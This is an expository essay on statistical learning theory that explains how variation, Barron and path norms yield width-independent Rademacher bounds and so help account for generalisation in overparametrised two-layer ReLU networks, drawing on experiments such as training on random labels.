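# Variation and Barron norms as an explanation of why overparametrised two-layer networks generalise

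## Why is it a puzzle that wide networks generalise?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The simplest kind that can represent more than a straight-line relationship has two layers. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a_1 relu(v_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m relu(v_m·x + b_m), with relu(z) = max(z, 0).

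Each term is a neuron. It computes a sum of the inputs with weights v_k, adds an offset b_k, replaces the total with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight a_k. The function is therefore made of flat pieces joined along folds, with at most one fold per neuron. The width m is the number of neurons. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters. The pair (v_k, b_k) is written w_k for short.

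Most of the theory concerns regression. There are n training examples, independent draws from one distribution, and each label obeys y = f*(x) + noise. The target function f* gives the expected label at x, and the noise averages to zero with variance σ². The training error is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the n examples, the test error is its expected value on a new example, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Because the noise on a new example has nothing to do with the trained network, the test error splits into two parts, a decomposition that E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use to handle noise:

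test error = expected (f(x) − f*(x))² + σ².

No predictor can have an expected test error below σ². A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the noise. Weight decay discourages large weights by adding a constant multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. A network is overparametrised when it has more parameters than there are training examples, though E and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires more neurons than examples.

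### What the classical theory led people to expect

The traditional worry about a large network is that its spare parameters will fit accidental features of the training sample. The usual guarantee shows that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once, so it holds whichever function training picks. This is possible only if the class is limited, which traditionally meant limiting the network's size. Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, derived guarantees of this kind for networks of threshold units, with sample sizes that depend on the number of nodes and weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, summarised the resulting advice that the number of examples should grow at least linearly with the number of parameters.

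On this view, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the model becomes rich enough to capture the target, then rising as it starts to capture noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote the textbook corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained two-layer networks of increasing width on 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with no explicit penalty. Thirty-two neurons were enough for zero training error. The theory gave reason to expect wider networks to do worse on new digits, but their test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the networks had more parameters than training examples.

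Belkin and colleagues later found that as a network widens, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern they named double descent. For a two-layer network trained on 4,000 MNIST images with ten output classes, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each pairing of an image with a class, or a width of roughly 50. Mathematicians have since derived the curve exactly for linear and other solvable models, but a complete theory for neural networks in general "remains elusive", according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

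### The random-label experiment

The classical account could still hold if training can reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions that the architecture allows. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a class picked at random. The pictures then carried no information about the labels, so no method could beat 10% accuracy on new ones. They trained the same networks on the true and random labels without retuning any settings. The results below come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation.

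| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

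The networks memorised noise almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily as that fraction increased, towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

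The last row of the table describes a two-layer network with ten outputs instead of one and about 24 parameters per training image. Trained on the true labels, it classifies only half the test images correctly, almost 50 percentage points below its training accuracy. The striking generalisation in this experiment comes from the convolutional networks, whose architecture suits images. The two-layer network poses a more modest puzzle, because it could have memorised the training set without learning anything that applies to new images, yet its test accuracy was five times what chance would give.

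I think this result is most useful because it constrains explanations of generalisation. The two-layer network had the same parameter count, architecture and training settings whether it was trained on true or random labels, yet its accuracy fell from training to test by about 50 points with true labels and 89 with random ones. So none of those things can account for the difference. An explanation needs a quantity that differs between the two trained networks, and the size of the weights is a candidate.

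Weight decay, as ordinarily applied, does not by itself explain why wide networks generalise. Switching it on changed the two-layer network's test accuracy from 50.51% to 50.39%, and Zhang and colleagues report that their fully connected networks could still fit random labels with it on. They also found that a smaller norm does not always come with a lower test error. With a kernel method, which learns a linear combination of fixed features, they fitted MNIST exactly using the coefficients of smallest norm. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Those two norms belong to different sets of features, so the result is evidence against using norms to compare functions across feature sets, but not against using a norm to rank functions within one class.

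### Why counting parameters can mislead

Suppose we replace a single neuron, a relu(v·x + b), with a thousand copies that share the same v and b but each have output weight a/1000. With 100 inputs, the parameter count rises from 102 to 102,000, but the function and its test error stay the same. The total contribution of the neurons, which is the sum of |a_k| times the length of w_k, also stays the same, where a_k is neuron k's output weight and w_k is its input weight vector.

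Training can produce something close to this redundancy. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks that minimise the training error plus a penalty on that same sum. They showed that neurons that switch on for the same training examples must point in parallel directions, so they measured complexity by the number of distinct directions rather than the number of neurons.

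The number of parameters can also understate how flexible a model is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall a standard example, the family of curves sin(αx). It has only one parameter, α, but with a large enough α it can match any pattern of plus and minus labels on arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can memorise any n labels on distinct inputs. They projected the inputs onto a direction in which no two coincide, and sorted them. They then placed the fold of each neuron just before a different sorted point, so that the neuron is zero at every earlier point. The first output weight can be set to fit the first label, the second to correct the error at the second point, and so on, because later neurons don't change the output at earlier points.

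The number of neurons needed is the same whether the labels are sensible or random, but the weights are very different. Suppose the n points lie on the interval from 0 to 1, a distance 1/n apart, and the neurons all have v = 1. If the labels satisfy y = x, a single neuron with output weight 1 fits all of them. If the labels alternate between +1 and −1, the function's slope has to alternate between 2n and −2n. Each fold then changes the slope by 4n, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to about 4n². For a thousand points, this sum is about four million, compared with 1 for y = x.

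### Bartlett's proposal

Bartlett put the idea into a theorem in 1998, under the subtitle "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". The shorter conference version, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, treats classification into two classes by networks of sigmoid units, which squash their input into a bounded range. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A. For a two-layer network with bounded inputs, the probability of misclassifying a new example is then at most the fraction of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a clear margin, plus a term of order

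A³ √(log d / n),

leaving out constants, the dependence on the margin and further logarithmic factors. The width m does not appear. A network may have any number of hidden units so long as the total weight stays bounded. Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples often worked, and as support for weight decay.

The theorem does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Small output weights guarantee a small total when the units are sigmoids, because a sigmoid's output is bounded. ReLU outputs are unbounded, and multiplying v_k and b_k by ten while dividing a_k by ten shrinks the output weight without changing the function. A sensible measure of size for ReLU networks therefore has to combine the two layers, as the variation and Barron norms do.

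More recent work on simpler models also supports the general idea. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, analysed linear regression and models with fixed random features. When they plotted test error against the norm of the fitted coefficients instead of the number of coefficients, double descent disappeared. In the overparametrised regime, the error rose with the norm, almost in a straight line when the regularisation penalty was small. They do not claim that this norm is the best measure of capacity, and their models do not learn features as a neural network does.

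### Three situations under one name

The claim that large networks "generalise despite fitting noise" covers three different situations. The norm argument rests on different premises in each, so it has to be judged separately for each.

In one case, the network could fit the noise but a penalty stops it. E and colleagues prove their main results for networks of this kind, as do Wang and Lin. If the penalty is strong enough, the training error settles near σ² rather than zero, because fitting the noise would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. This is consistent with classical statistics, except that the penalty applies to the size of the weights rather than their number. The norm argument is most direct here because training is designed to keep the norm small. It remains to be shown that a small norm guarantees a small generalisation gap and that a network with a small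 norm can closely approximate f*.

In another situation the labels have no noise and the network fits them exactly. Zero training error is then no sign of overfitting, because f* itself has zero training error. But many functions pass through the same points, and something has to select a good one. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this case by training a network with 4 hidden neurons on MNIST, relabelling every image with that network's own answers, and then training wider networks on 2,000 of the relabelled images. As width increased, test error kept falling even after training error had reached zero. A norm could explain this without any penalty for misfit. If f* has a small norm, then the smallest-norm function through the data has a norm no larger, however many examples there are. This explanation works only if training finds such a function and real targets have small norms. On the second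 condition, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a preference for simple functions explains good predictions only if there is some reason to think that simple functions suit the task.

The hardest case is a network that fits noisy labels exactly. Its training error is zero and its test error is at least σ², so its generalisation gap is at least σ² with any amount of data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, no bound on the gap can shrink below that level. By contrast, f* has a training error near σ² and a test error of σ², so it has almost no gap. Explaining why exact fitting of noise does little harm therefore requires bounding the distance from f* without relying on a bound on the gap.

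The harm done by fitting noisy labels varies a great deal. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compares five methods that all fit the same 4,096 noisy labels, on a classification task where the best possible error rate is 15%. A full-depth decision tree has an error rate 13.1 percentage points above that, while a purpose-built method is only 0.1 points above it. The purpose-built method stores every training label in a look-up table, returns the stored label for any input it has seen, and takes a majority vote among similar examples for the rest. A ReLU network could imitate this method only by adding a narrow spike at each mislabelled example. Its norm would then be large but its test error would stay close to the best possible, so a small norm is not necessary for good prediction.

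For neural networks, the evidence is mixed. Neyshabur and colleagues randomised 5% of the labels in their relabelled data and saw no significant overfitting as width grew, whereas *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports that fitting noisy labels exactly usually causes a moderate, lasting increase in deep networks' test error. The norm argument is also weakest for noisy labels, because they behave like the alternating labels in the example above, and a network needs larger weights the more noisy points it has to fit.

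## What do the variation, Barron and path norms measure?

A measure of a ReLU neuron's size has to combine its two layers, and the usual choice is |a| times the length of w = (v, b). Adding this up over the neurons gives a norm of the network's weights, and two versions are in common use:

scaled variation norm = sum over k of |a_k| ‖w_k‖

l1 path norm = sum over k of |a_k| ‖w_k‖₁

Here ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖w‖₁ is the l1 length, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A path runs from one input through one neuron to the output. The l1 path norm is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute value of the product of the two weights on the path, with the offset b_k treated as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. Wang and Lin avoid the term "path norm" for the Euclidean version because a Euclidean length does not split into a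 sum over paths, but Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, use it for a Euclidean version that leaves out the offsets.

Both of these norms are defined on a network's weights. The network's predictions depend only on the function it computes, and many choices of weights give the same function. The variation norm and the Barron norm are defined on the function itself.

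### From a list of weights to a function

Take f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1. No finite ReLU network computes it exactly, because a finite network consists of straight pieces. But m neurons with evenly spaced folds, each with v = 1 and output weight 2/m, come close, and closer as m grows. If we leave out the offsets, their total size is 2 for every m. In the limit the sum becomes an integral,

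x² = ∫₀¹ 2 relu(x − t) dt,

which describes a network of infinite width and total size 2.

The general form replaces the list of neurons with a signed measure α, which assigns a positive or negative amount of output weight to each region of the space of possible pairs (v, b):

f(x) = ∫ relu(v·x + b) dα(v, b).

A finite network is the case in which α consists of amounts a_k at m points w_k. For general α, the total size is ∫ ‖w‖ d|α|, where |α| counts negative amounts as positive. The variation norm of f is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the total size over all measures that represent f on the inputs of interest.

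*Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) defines such a norm through finite networks, as the smallest M for which networks of total size at most M come arbitrarily close to f. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) describes the functions of norm at most B geometrically. Apart from an added constant, they are B times the weighted averages of single neurons of size 1 and their negatives, together with the limits of such averages. The average of two such functions therefore also has norm at most B. By contrast, the average of two networks of width m generally needs 2m neurons.

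The word "smallest" matters because a function has many representing measures. Wang and Lin leave it out. They define the norm of the target function as the size of a signed measure that they describe as "uniquely determined" by the function, but it is not unique. Since relu(2z) = 2 relu(z), a neuron with input weights 2w and output weight 1 computes the same function as a neuron with input weights w and output weight 2, and these are different measures. That ambiguity is harmless, because both measures have the same size. A more serious one remains even if every v has length 1. For every x,

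relu(x) − relu(−x) − relu(x − 1) + relu(1 − x) = 1.

Wang and Lin treat functions that differ by a constant as identical. These four neurons, with a total size of 4, therefore represent the zero function, as does a network with no neurons.

Wang and Lin's supplement does not close the gap. Its proof starts from a theorem in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019). That theorem establishes uniqueness only among even measures, which give equal weight to (v, b) and (−v, −b) when the fold is at v·x = b, and it keeps a separate linear term. Wang and Lin turn the linear term into two more neurons and conclude that the combined measure is unique. This shows that their recipe yields a single measure, but other measures can still represent the same function. Taking the infimum repairs the definition. Their approximation theorem still holds,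 because its proof needs only some representing measure whose size is close to the norm.

### The Barron norm

E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, write the same idea as an average. Draw a neuron (a, v, b) at random from a probability distribution ρ, and let f(x) be the expected value of a relu(v·x + b). The Barron norm is the smallest expected size of a neuron over all the distributions that produce f:

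‖f‖_B = infimum over ρ of E[ |a| (‖v‖₁ + |b|) ].

For ReLU, the Barron norm equals the variation norm if both use the l1 length. Dividing a signed measure of total size M by M turns it into a probability distribution, and multiplying the output weights by M restores the function.

One could also average a higher power of the neurons' sizes and take the corresponding root, or use the largest size. E and colleagues prove that for ReLU these seemingly stricter choices all give the same norm. Suppose a distribution has mean size M. Draw the neurons instead with probability proportional to their size, and rescale each one to size M. The average function stays the same, because a neuron of size 2M, for example, is halved but drawn twice as often. Every neuron now has size M, so the mean and the maximum are equal. This equal-size form allows a modest random sample of neurons to approximate f.

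The argument depends on rescaling, so the Barron and variation norms differ for sigmoid or tanh units. Li, Liu and Shi (2026) show in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* that the Barron and variation spaces still coincide when each unit raises the ReLU to a fixed whole-number power.

The search over distributions also distinguishes the Barron norm from the norm of a kernel method. If we fix the distribution of the pairs (v, b) in advance, scale each pair to length 1, and adjust only the output weights, the root mean square of those weights gives a kernel norm. E and colleagues prove that the Barron space, the set of functions with finite Barron norm, is the union of these kernel spaces over all possible distributions, and that the Barron norm is the infimum of the corresponding kernel norms. A function therefore has a small Barron norm if its kernel norm is small for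 at least one distribution, and this distribution may differ from one function to another.

### With one input, the norm measures total bending

For functions of a single input there is an exact formula. Savarese and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the offsets and an added constant are free, the variation norm is

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. For a function made of straight pieces, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes of slope at the folds.

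The integral arises because a neuron a relu(vx + b) changes the slope by a|v| at its fold and nowhere else. The neurons that share a fold must together produce the function's change of slope there, so their total size is at least the absolute value of that change. Each can face right, like relu(x − t), or left, like relu(t − x). Both bend the function equally at t and differ only by the straight line x − t. Choosing the directions well usually gives the function its overall slope without increasing the norm. This fails for a function that is steep but hardly bends, and the other term then determines the norm. For example, the line f(x) = βx has no folds but has norm 2|β|, which the pair relu(βx) − relu(−βx) achieves.

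Now consider a triangular bump of height 1 that rises from zero at −h to its peak at 0 and returns to zero at h:

f(x) = (1/h) [relu(x + h) − 2 relu(x) + relu(x − h)].

The bump's slope goes from 0 to 1/h, then to −1/h, then back to 0. The absolute changes are 1/h, 2/h and 1/h, and the slopes at both ends are zero, so the norm is 4/h. No network of any width can produce this bump with a smaller total size. Reducing h from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the norm from 40 to 400, even though the bump gets closer to zero on average. The integral of f², which is 2h/3, falls from about 0.067 to 0.0067.

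The same applies to a network that bends sharply to fit one mislabelled example. The slope changes of the earlier zigzag through n alternating labels add up to about 4n², so the formula shows that every network that computes it, however it is constructed, has at least that total size.

### Large weights can compute a function of norm zero

Take two neurons with the same v and b, where w has length 1, and give them output weights of 1000 and −1000. The scaled variation norm of these weights is 2000. The network outputs zero for every input, so the variation norm of its function is 0. A neuron that never switches on for any input of interest is wasteful in the same way, because it adds to the norm of the weights and nothing to the function. In general, as long as both sides measure length in the same way,

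variation norm of the function ≤ norm of any weights that compute it.

A small weight norm therefore proves that the function's norm is small, but a large weight norm does not prove that the function's norm is large. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, also give an inequality in the other direction, that the l1 path norm is at most twice the Barron norm if the weights come from a distribution related to the Barron norm. The two cancelling neurons show that this inequality can fail for arbitrary weights.

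Li and colleagues argue that the path norm is a meaningful measure of complexity because it depends on how the weights represent the function. This is hard to accept as an account of generalisation, since two networks that compute the same function have the same test error. A better, practical defence is that the path norm is easy to compute and bounds the norm of the function from above, and that penalising it discourages wasteful representations of the function.

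Exact duplicates are easy to remove. Parhi and Nowak state that when a network is in a reduced form in which no two neurons share a fold, the sum of |a_k| ‖v_k‖ equals the norm of the function, which does not count offsets or any linear part. One can therefore compute the norm by merging the neurons that share a fold and then taking this sum.

Near-duplicates are more awkward. The network

1000 relu(x) − 1000 relu(x − 0.000001)

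has two separate folds and a norm of 2000, although its output always lies between 0 and 0.001. For most purposes it is indistinguishable from the zero function, whose norm is 0. Even the exact norm of a trained network's function can therefore greatly overstate the complexity of what the network has learned, because a function very close to it may have a far smaller norm.

### Several inputs and the Radon transform

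With several inputs, a neuron's fold is a hyperplane, the set where v·x + b = 0. A formula for total bending has to sort these folds by direction and position. The tool for this is the Radon transform, which integrates f over every hyperplane. For a fixed direction, the result is a function of one number t, the hyperplane's signed distance from the origin.

Integration blurs the folds, so a filter has to sharpen them again. After that step, the second derivative in t turns each neuron into a spike at its own direction and position, with mass a_k ‖v_k‖. The total absolute mass of the spikes is

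‖f‖_R = c_d ∫ |∂_t² Λ^(d−1) R f|,

where R is the Radon transform, Λ^(d−1) is the filter and c_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). This is the form that Parhi and Nowak use. Ongie and colleagues had shown in 2019 that such a quantity equals the variation norm when offsets and a linear term are free. For functions with folds, the integral stands for the total mass of a measure, since ordinary derivatives do not exist there. With one input the expression reduces to ∫ |f″|. The filter amounts to d − 1 derivatives, which makes d + 1 in all, so the smoothness that suffices for a finite norm increases with the number of inputs.

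Ongie and colleagues also show that no kernel method has a norm equal to this one, so choosing a different kernel would not remove the difference between this norm and those of kernel methods.

The spikes contain no information about straight lines, so they cannot distinguish functions that differ only by a straight line. Unser (2022), in *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform*, gives the example of relu(x − t), ½|x − t|, and a ReLU neuron with a skip connection, which is a linear term passed directly from the input to the output. Unser warns that this ambiguity puts some published conclusions about ReLU networks in doubt, and gives a formulation that removes it.

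‖f‖_R is only a seminorm because it is zero for every function β·x + c. Parhi and Nowak turn it into a norm by adding |f(0)| and the sum of |f(e_k) − f(0)| over the d coordinates, where e_k has kth coordinate 1 and all others 0. They prove that this norm is equivalent to the variation norm on the unit ball, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. Their proof relies on the functions β·x + c forming a finite-dimensional space. It does not give the constants, which may depend on d, so the equivalence does not show how a bound behaves when d is large.

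### Barron's Fourier norm gives only an upper bound

The Barron norm of E and colleagues is not the norm that Barron used in 1993. Barron wrote f as a superposition of waves, with amplitude f̂(ω) at frequency ω, and measured it by ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω. For ReLU networks the relevant version squares the frequency:

γ(f) = ∫ ‖ω‖₁² |f̂(ω)| dω,

taking the smallest value over all the ways of extending f beyond the inputs of interest. E and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that

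‖f‖_B ≤ 2γ(f) + 2‖∇f(0)‖₁ + 2|f(0)|,

where ∇f(0) is the vector of slopes at the origin.

The square comes from the second derivative. The wave cos(ωx) has a second derivative of size ω² |cos(ωx)|, which averages 2ω²/π. Its total bending over an interval of length 1 is therefore about 0.64ω², while its Fourier norm is ω². The variation norm of a sum of waves is at most the sum of their variation norms.

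The variation norm does not bound the Fourier norm. If the Fourier norm γ(f) is finite, the second derivatives of f are continuous, so f cannot have a fold. A single neuron of size 1 whose fold passes through the inputs therefore has an infinite Fourier norm, although its variation norm is at most 1. We can use the Fourier norm to show that a smooth function has a small variation norm, but not to measure a ReLU network itself. DeVore and colleagues give a similar one-way bound for their variation norm, with a constant that depends only on the diameter of the set of inputs.

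### Conventions that change the numbers

Papers differ in how they measure the input weights, whether they penalise offsets, and whether they allow an unpenalised linear term. The last column of the table gives the norm of the linear function β·x under each convention.

| Source | Length of input weights | Offsets | Norm of β·x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Lin, penalty on the weights | Euclidean | included | at most 2‖β‖ |
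| Wang and Lin, norm of the target | Euclidean | free | 2‖β‖ |
| E and colleagues | l1 | included | at most 2‖β‖₁ |
| Savarese and colleagues, one input | absolute value | free | 2‖β‖ |
| Ongie and colleagues, with a free linear term | Euclidean | free | 0 |
| Parhi and Nowak, seminorm | Euclidean | free | 0 |

The choice between l1 and Euclidean length can matter a great deal with many inputs. For any v with d entries,

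‖v‖ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖.

The lengths are equal for a neuron that depends on a single input, and they differ by the maximum factor, √d, for a neuron that weights all inputs equally. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the factor can reach 28. If the length includes the offset, √d becomes √(d + 1). Wang and Lin use a similar comparison to show that their own space contains a version of the Barron space. They allow a factor of √d, which is unnecessary in that direction because the Euclidean length never exceeds the l1 length.

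The Euclidean norm does not always give the better number, because a fair comparison with the l1 norm must also match the scale of the data. Theorems that use the l1 norm often let each input range from 0 to 1, whereas those that use the Euclidean norm often require the whole input vector to have length at most 1. For an image with 784 pixels, meeting the Euclidean condition means dividing the pixels by 28 and multiplying the input weights by 28 to keep the function the same. After this rescaling, a neuron that reads one pixel is 28 times larger in the Euclidean norm than in the original l1 norm, while a neuron that weights all pixels equally has the same size in both. The l1 convention therefore favours functions built from neurons that depend on few inputs.

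Penalising offsets makes the norm depend on where a function bends. With one input and the Euclidean length, a bend at position t adds √(1 + t²) to the norm per unit change of slope, whichever way the neuron faces. A triangular bump of half-width 0.1 has a norm of about 40 when centred at 0 and about 126 when centred at 3. Without the penalty, the norm is 40 in both places. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the offsets would substantially change their results.

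The effect is milder on a bounded set of inputs. If every input has length at most 1, a neuron with ‖v‖ = 1 whose fold crosses that set has an offset between −1 and 1, so including the offset raises the neuron's size by a factor of at most √2. DeVore and colleagues adapt the norm further to the set of inputs, using weighted versions that give a smaller penalty to folds near the set's edge.

Adding a skip connection changes which functions have a small norm. If the target is β·x and ‖β‖ = 10, its norm is 20 under the convention that Wang and Lin use for targets, but 0 under the seminorm that leaves out the skip connection's weights. Fitting β·x + c still requires estimating d + 1 numbers from the data, and a bound stated in terms of the seminorm has to account for them separately.

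The factor 1/m in the path norm is a matter of notation. E and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues all write the network as an average of m neurons instead of a sum, and they put the same factor into the path norm. Replacing a_k by a_k/m converts one form into the other without changing the value of the norm. But inserting the weights of a network written as a sum into the formula with 1/m gives a result that is too small by a factor of m, so the norm appears to shrink as the network gets wider even when the function does not change.

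## Why does the bound not grow with the number of neurons?

A guarantee that holds for every network of a given norm needs a measure of how flexible those networks are as a group. The usual choice is the Rademacher complexity. Attach a random sign ε_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each training input x_i, and find how closely the functions in a class F can match the signs:

Rad(F) = average over the signs of [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) ],

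where sup is the least upper bound. A class that contains a single function has complexity zero, because the signs have nothing to do with that function and the products average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity of at least 1. The random-label experiment tested networks in much the same way.

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and B, and that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most A times that amount. A standard theorem, which E and colleagues use in their 2018 paper, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

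|test error − training error| ≤ 2A Rad(F) + B √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

with Rad(F) averaged over training sets. The last term does not involve the network at all, so width can enter only through Rad(F).

### From a wide network to a single neuron

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) proves bounds on Rad(F) that do not depend on width. The proof is by induction over layers and also covers deeper networks, but a short argument is enough for two layers. We treat the offset as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1, so that a neuron computes relu(w·x). Let R be the greatest length of any input, including this extra coordinate, and let F contain the two-layer networks of every width whose scaled variation norm is at most Q.

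Dividing w_k by its length and multiplying a_k by the same number does not change the function:

f(x) = Σ_k a_k ‖w_k‖ relu(u_k·x), where u_k = w_k/‖w_k‖.

The network is now a weighted combination of neurons of length 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most Q. Summing over the training inputs first gives

Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) = Σ_k a_k ‖w_k‖ S(u_k), where S(u) = Σ_i ε_i relu(u·x_i).

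S(u) measures how well a single neuron pointing along u matches the signs. A weighted sum of these values cannot exceed the total absolute weight times the largest |S(u)|, so the whole sum is at most Q sup |S(u)|. This step removes the width from the bound. A million neurons with a total weight of Q cannot match the signs any better than one neuron with the best direction and all of the weight.

The absolute value is there because output weights can be negative, and removing it multiplies the bound by 2. Let u have any length up to 1. Then u = 0 is allowed, so sup S(u) and sup (−S(u)) are both at least 0, and sup |S(u)| is at most their sum. Reversing all the signs turns one supremum into the other, so they have the same average.

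To remove the ReLU, we use the contraction inequality, which relies on the fact that relu never moves two numbers further apart. Consider the first sign alone. Averaging over its two values gives half the supremum, over pairs u and u′, of

relu(u·x_1) − relu(u′·x_1) + (remaining terms for u) + (remaining terms for u′).

The difference between the first two terms is at most |u·x_1 − u′·x_1|. Since swapping u and u′ leaves the remaining terms unchanged, we can drop the absolute value without changing the supremum. So replacing relu(u·x_1) by u·x_1 cannot lower the average. Doing the same for the other signs gives

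average of sup S(u) ≤ average of sup Σ_i ε_i u·x_i.

What is left is linear in u. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the supremum over vectors u of length at most 1 is the length of the vector Σ_i ε_i x_i. The squared length of this vector averages Σ_i ‖x_i‖², because each cross term ε_i ε_j x_i·x_j averages to zero. The average length is therefore at most R√n. After multiplying by 2Q and dividing by n, we have

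Rad(F) ≤ 2QR/√n.

For the l1 path norm only the last step changes. The supremum is then the largest entry of Σ_i ε_i x_i in absolute value. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, each entry is typically of order √n or less, and taking the largest of d entries adds only a logarithmic factor. E and colleagues give the result as

Rad(F) ≤ 2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n).

If the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most A, as in Bartlett's theorem, the l1 path norm is at most A². The bound therefore grows as A², whereas Bartlett's bound for sigmoid networks grows as A³.

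The bound on Rad(F) cannot be improved much. Because z = relu(z) − relu(−z), the class contains every linear function w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ Q/2. These functions alone have a complexity of at least QR/(2√(2n)) when all the inputs have length R, which is within a factor of 6 of the upper bound. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) derives a lower bound from the same identity, and *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) also obtains one from linear functions, for networks of any depth. Proofs that the error falls somewhat faster than 1/√n have to use finer tools than the complexity of the whole class.

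Some ways of measuring the weights give a bound that depends on the width. Splitting a neuron of size 1 into m copies, each with output weight 1/m, leaves the sum of |a_k| ‖w_k‖ unchanged, as before. But if we measure size by the largest ‖w_k‖ times the Euclidean length of the output weights, the split reduces it to 1/√m, so a wider network can compute a function √m times as large within the same limit. The upper bound of Neyshabur and colleagues contains a factor √m for this measure. They nevertheless say, citing a kernel argument, that this measure controls the capacity of two-layer networks at any width, but the example of the m copies shows that this is false for a plain sum of neurons.

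### What the bound gives in numbers

If Q = 10, there are a million training examples, and inputs have length at most 1 (so R = √2 once the extra input is included), then the Rademacher complexity is at most 0.028. If the loss is also between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction (A = B = 1), the generalisation gap is below about 0.06 with 99% probability.

The alternative is to count parameters. Lei and Xie compare norm-based bounds with one of order √(dm/n), which comes from the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the networks can produce every pattern of two labels. With 100 inputs the two approaches give:

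| Width | Parameters | Norm bound, Q = 10 | Parameter-counting bound, without constants and logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10,200 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 102,000,000 | 0.06 | 10 |

The first row does not show which method is better, because the last column leaves out constants. The second row is more informative, because the parameter-counting bound is vacuous there. It allows a gap of 10, but the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1.

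The norm bound is the same in both rows only because Q is the same. If a wider network ends up with a larger norm, the bound grows too, so using the theorem to explain why wide networks generalise also requires explaining what determines the norm.

The same inequality limits how much noise a network of small norm can memorise. If the class can match every pattern of signs on the n inputs, its complexity is at least 1, so Q must be at least √n/(2R). For a million inputs with R = √2, this minimum is about 354. The Q actually needed can be far higher, as it was for the earlier zigzag.

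The derivation fixes Q before training, whereas the norm of a trained network is known only afterwards. E and colleagues deal with this by applying the bound to the classes with Q = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and giving the class with Q = l a share of the failure probability δ proportional to 1/l². The shares add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For a network whose weights have l1 path norm P, the result is

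|test error − training error| ≤ 4A (P + 1) √(2 ln(2d)/n) + B √(2 ln(2c(P + 1)²/δ)/n),

where c = π²/6. Not knowing the norm in advance therefore costs only the added 1 and a logarithm.

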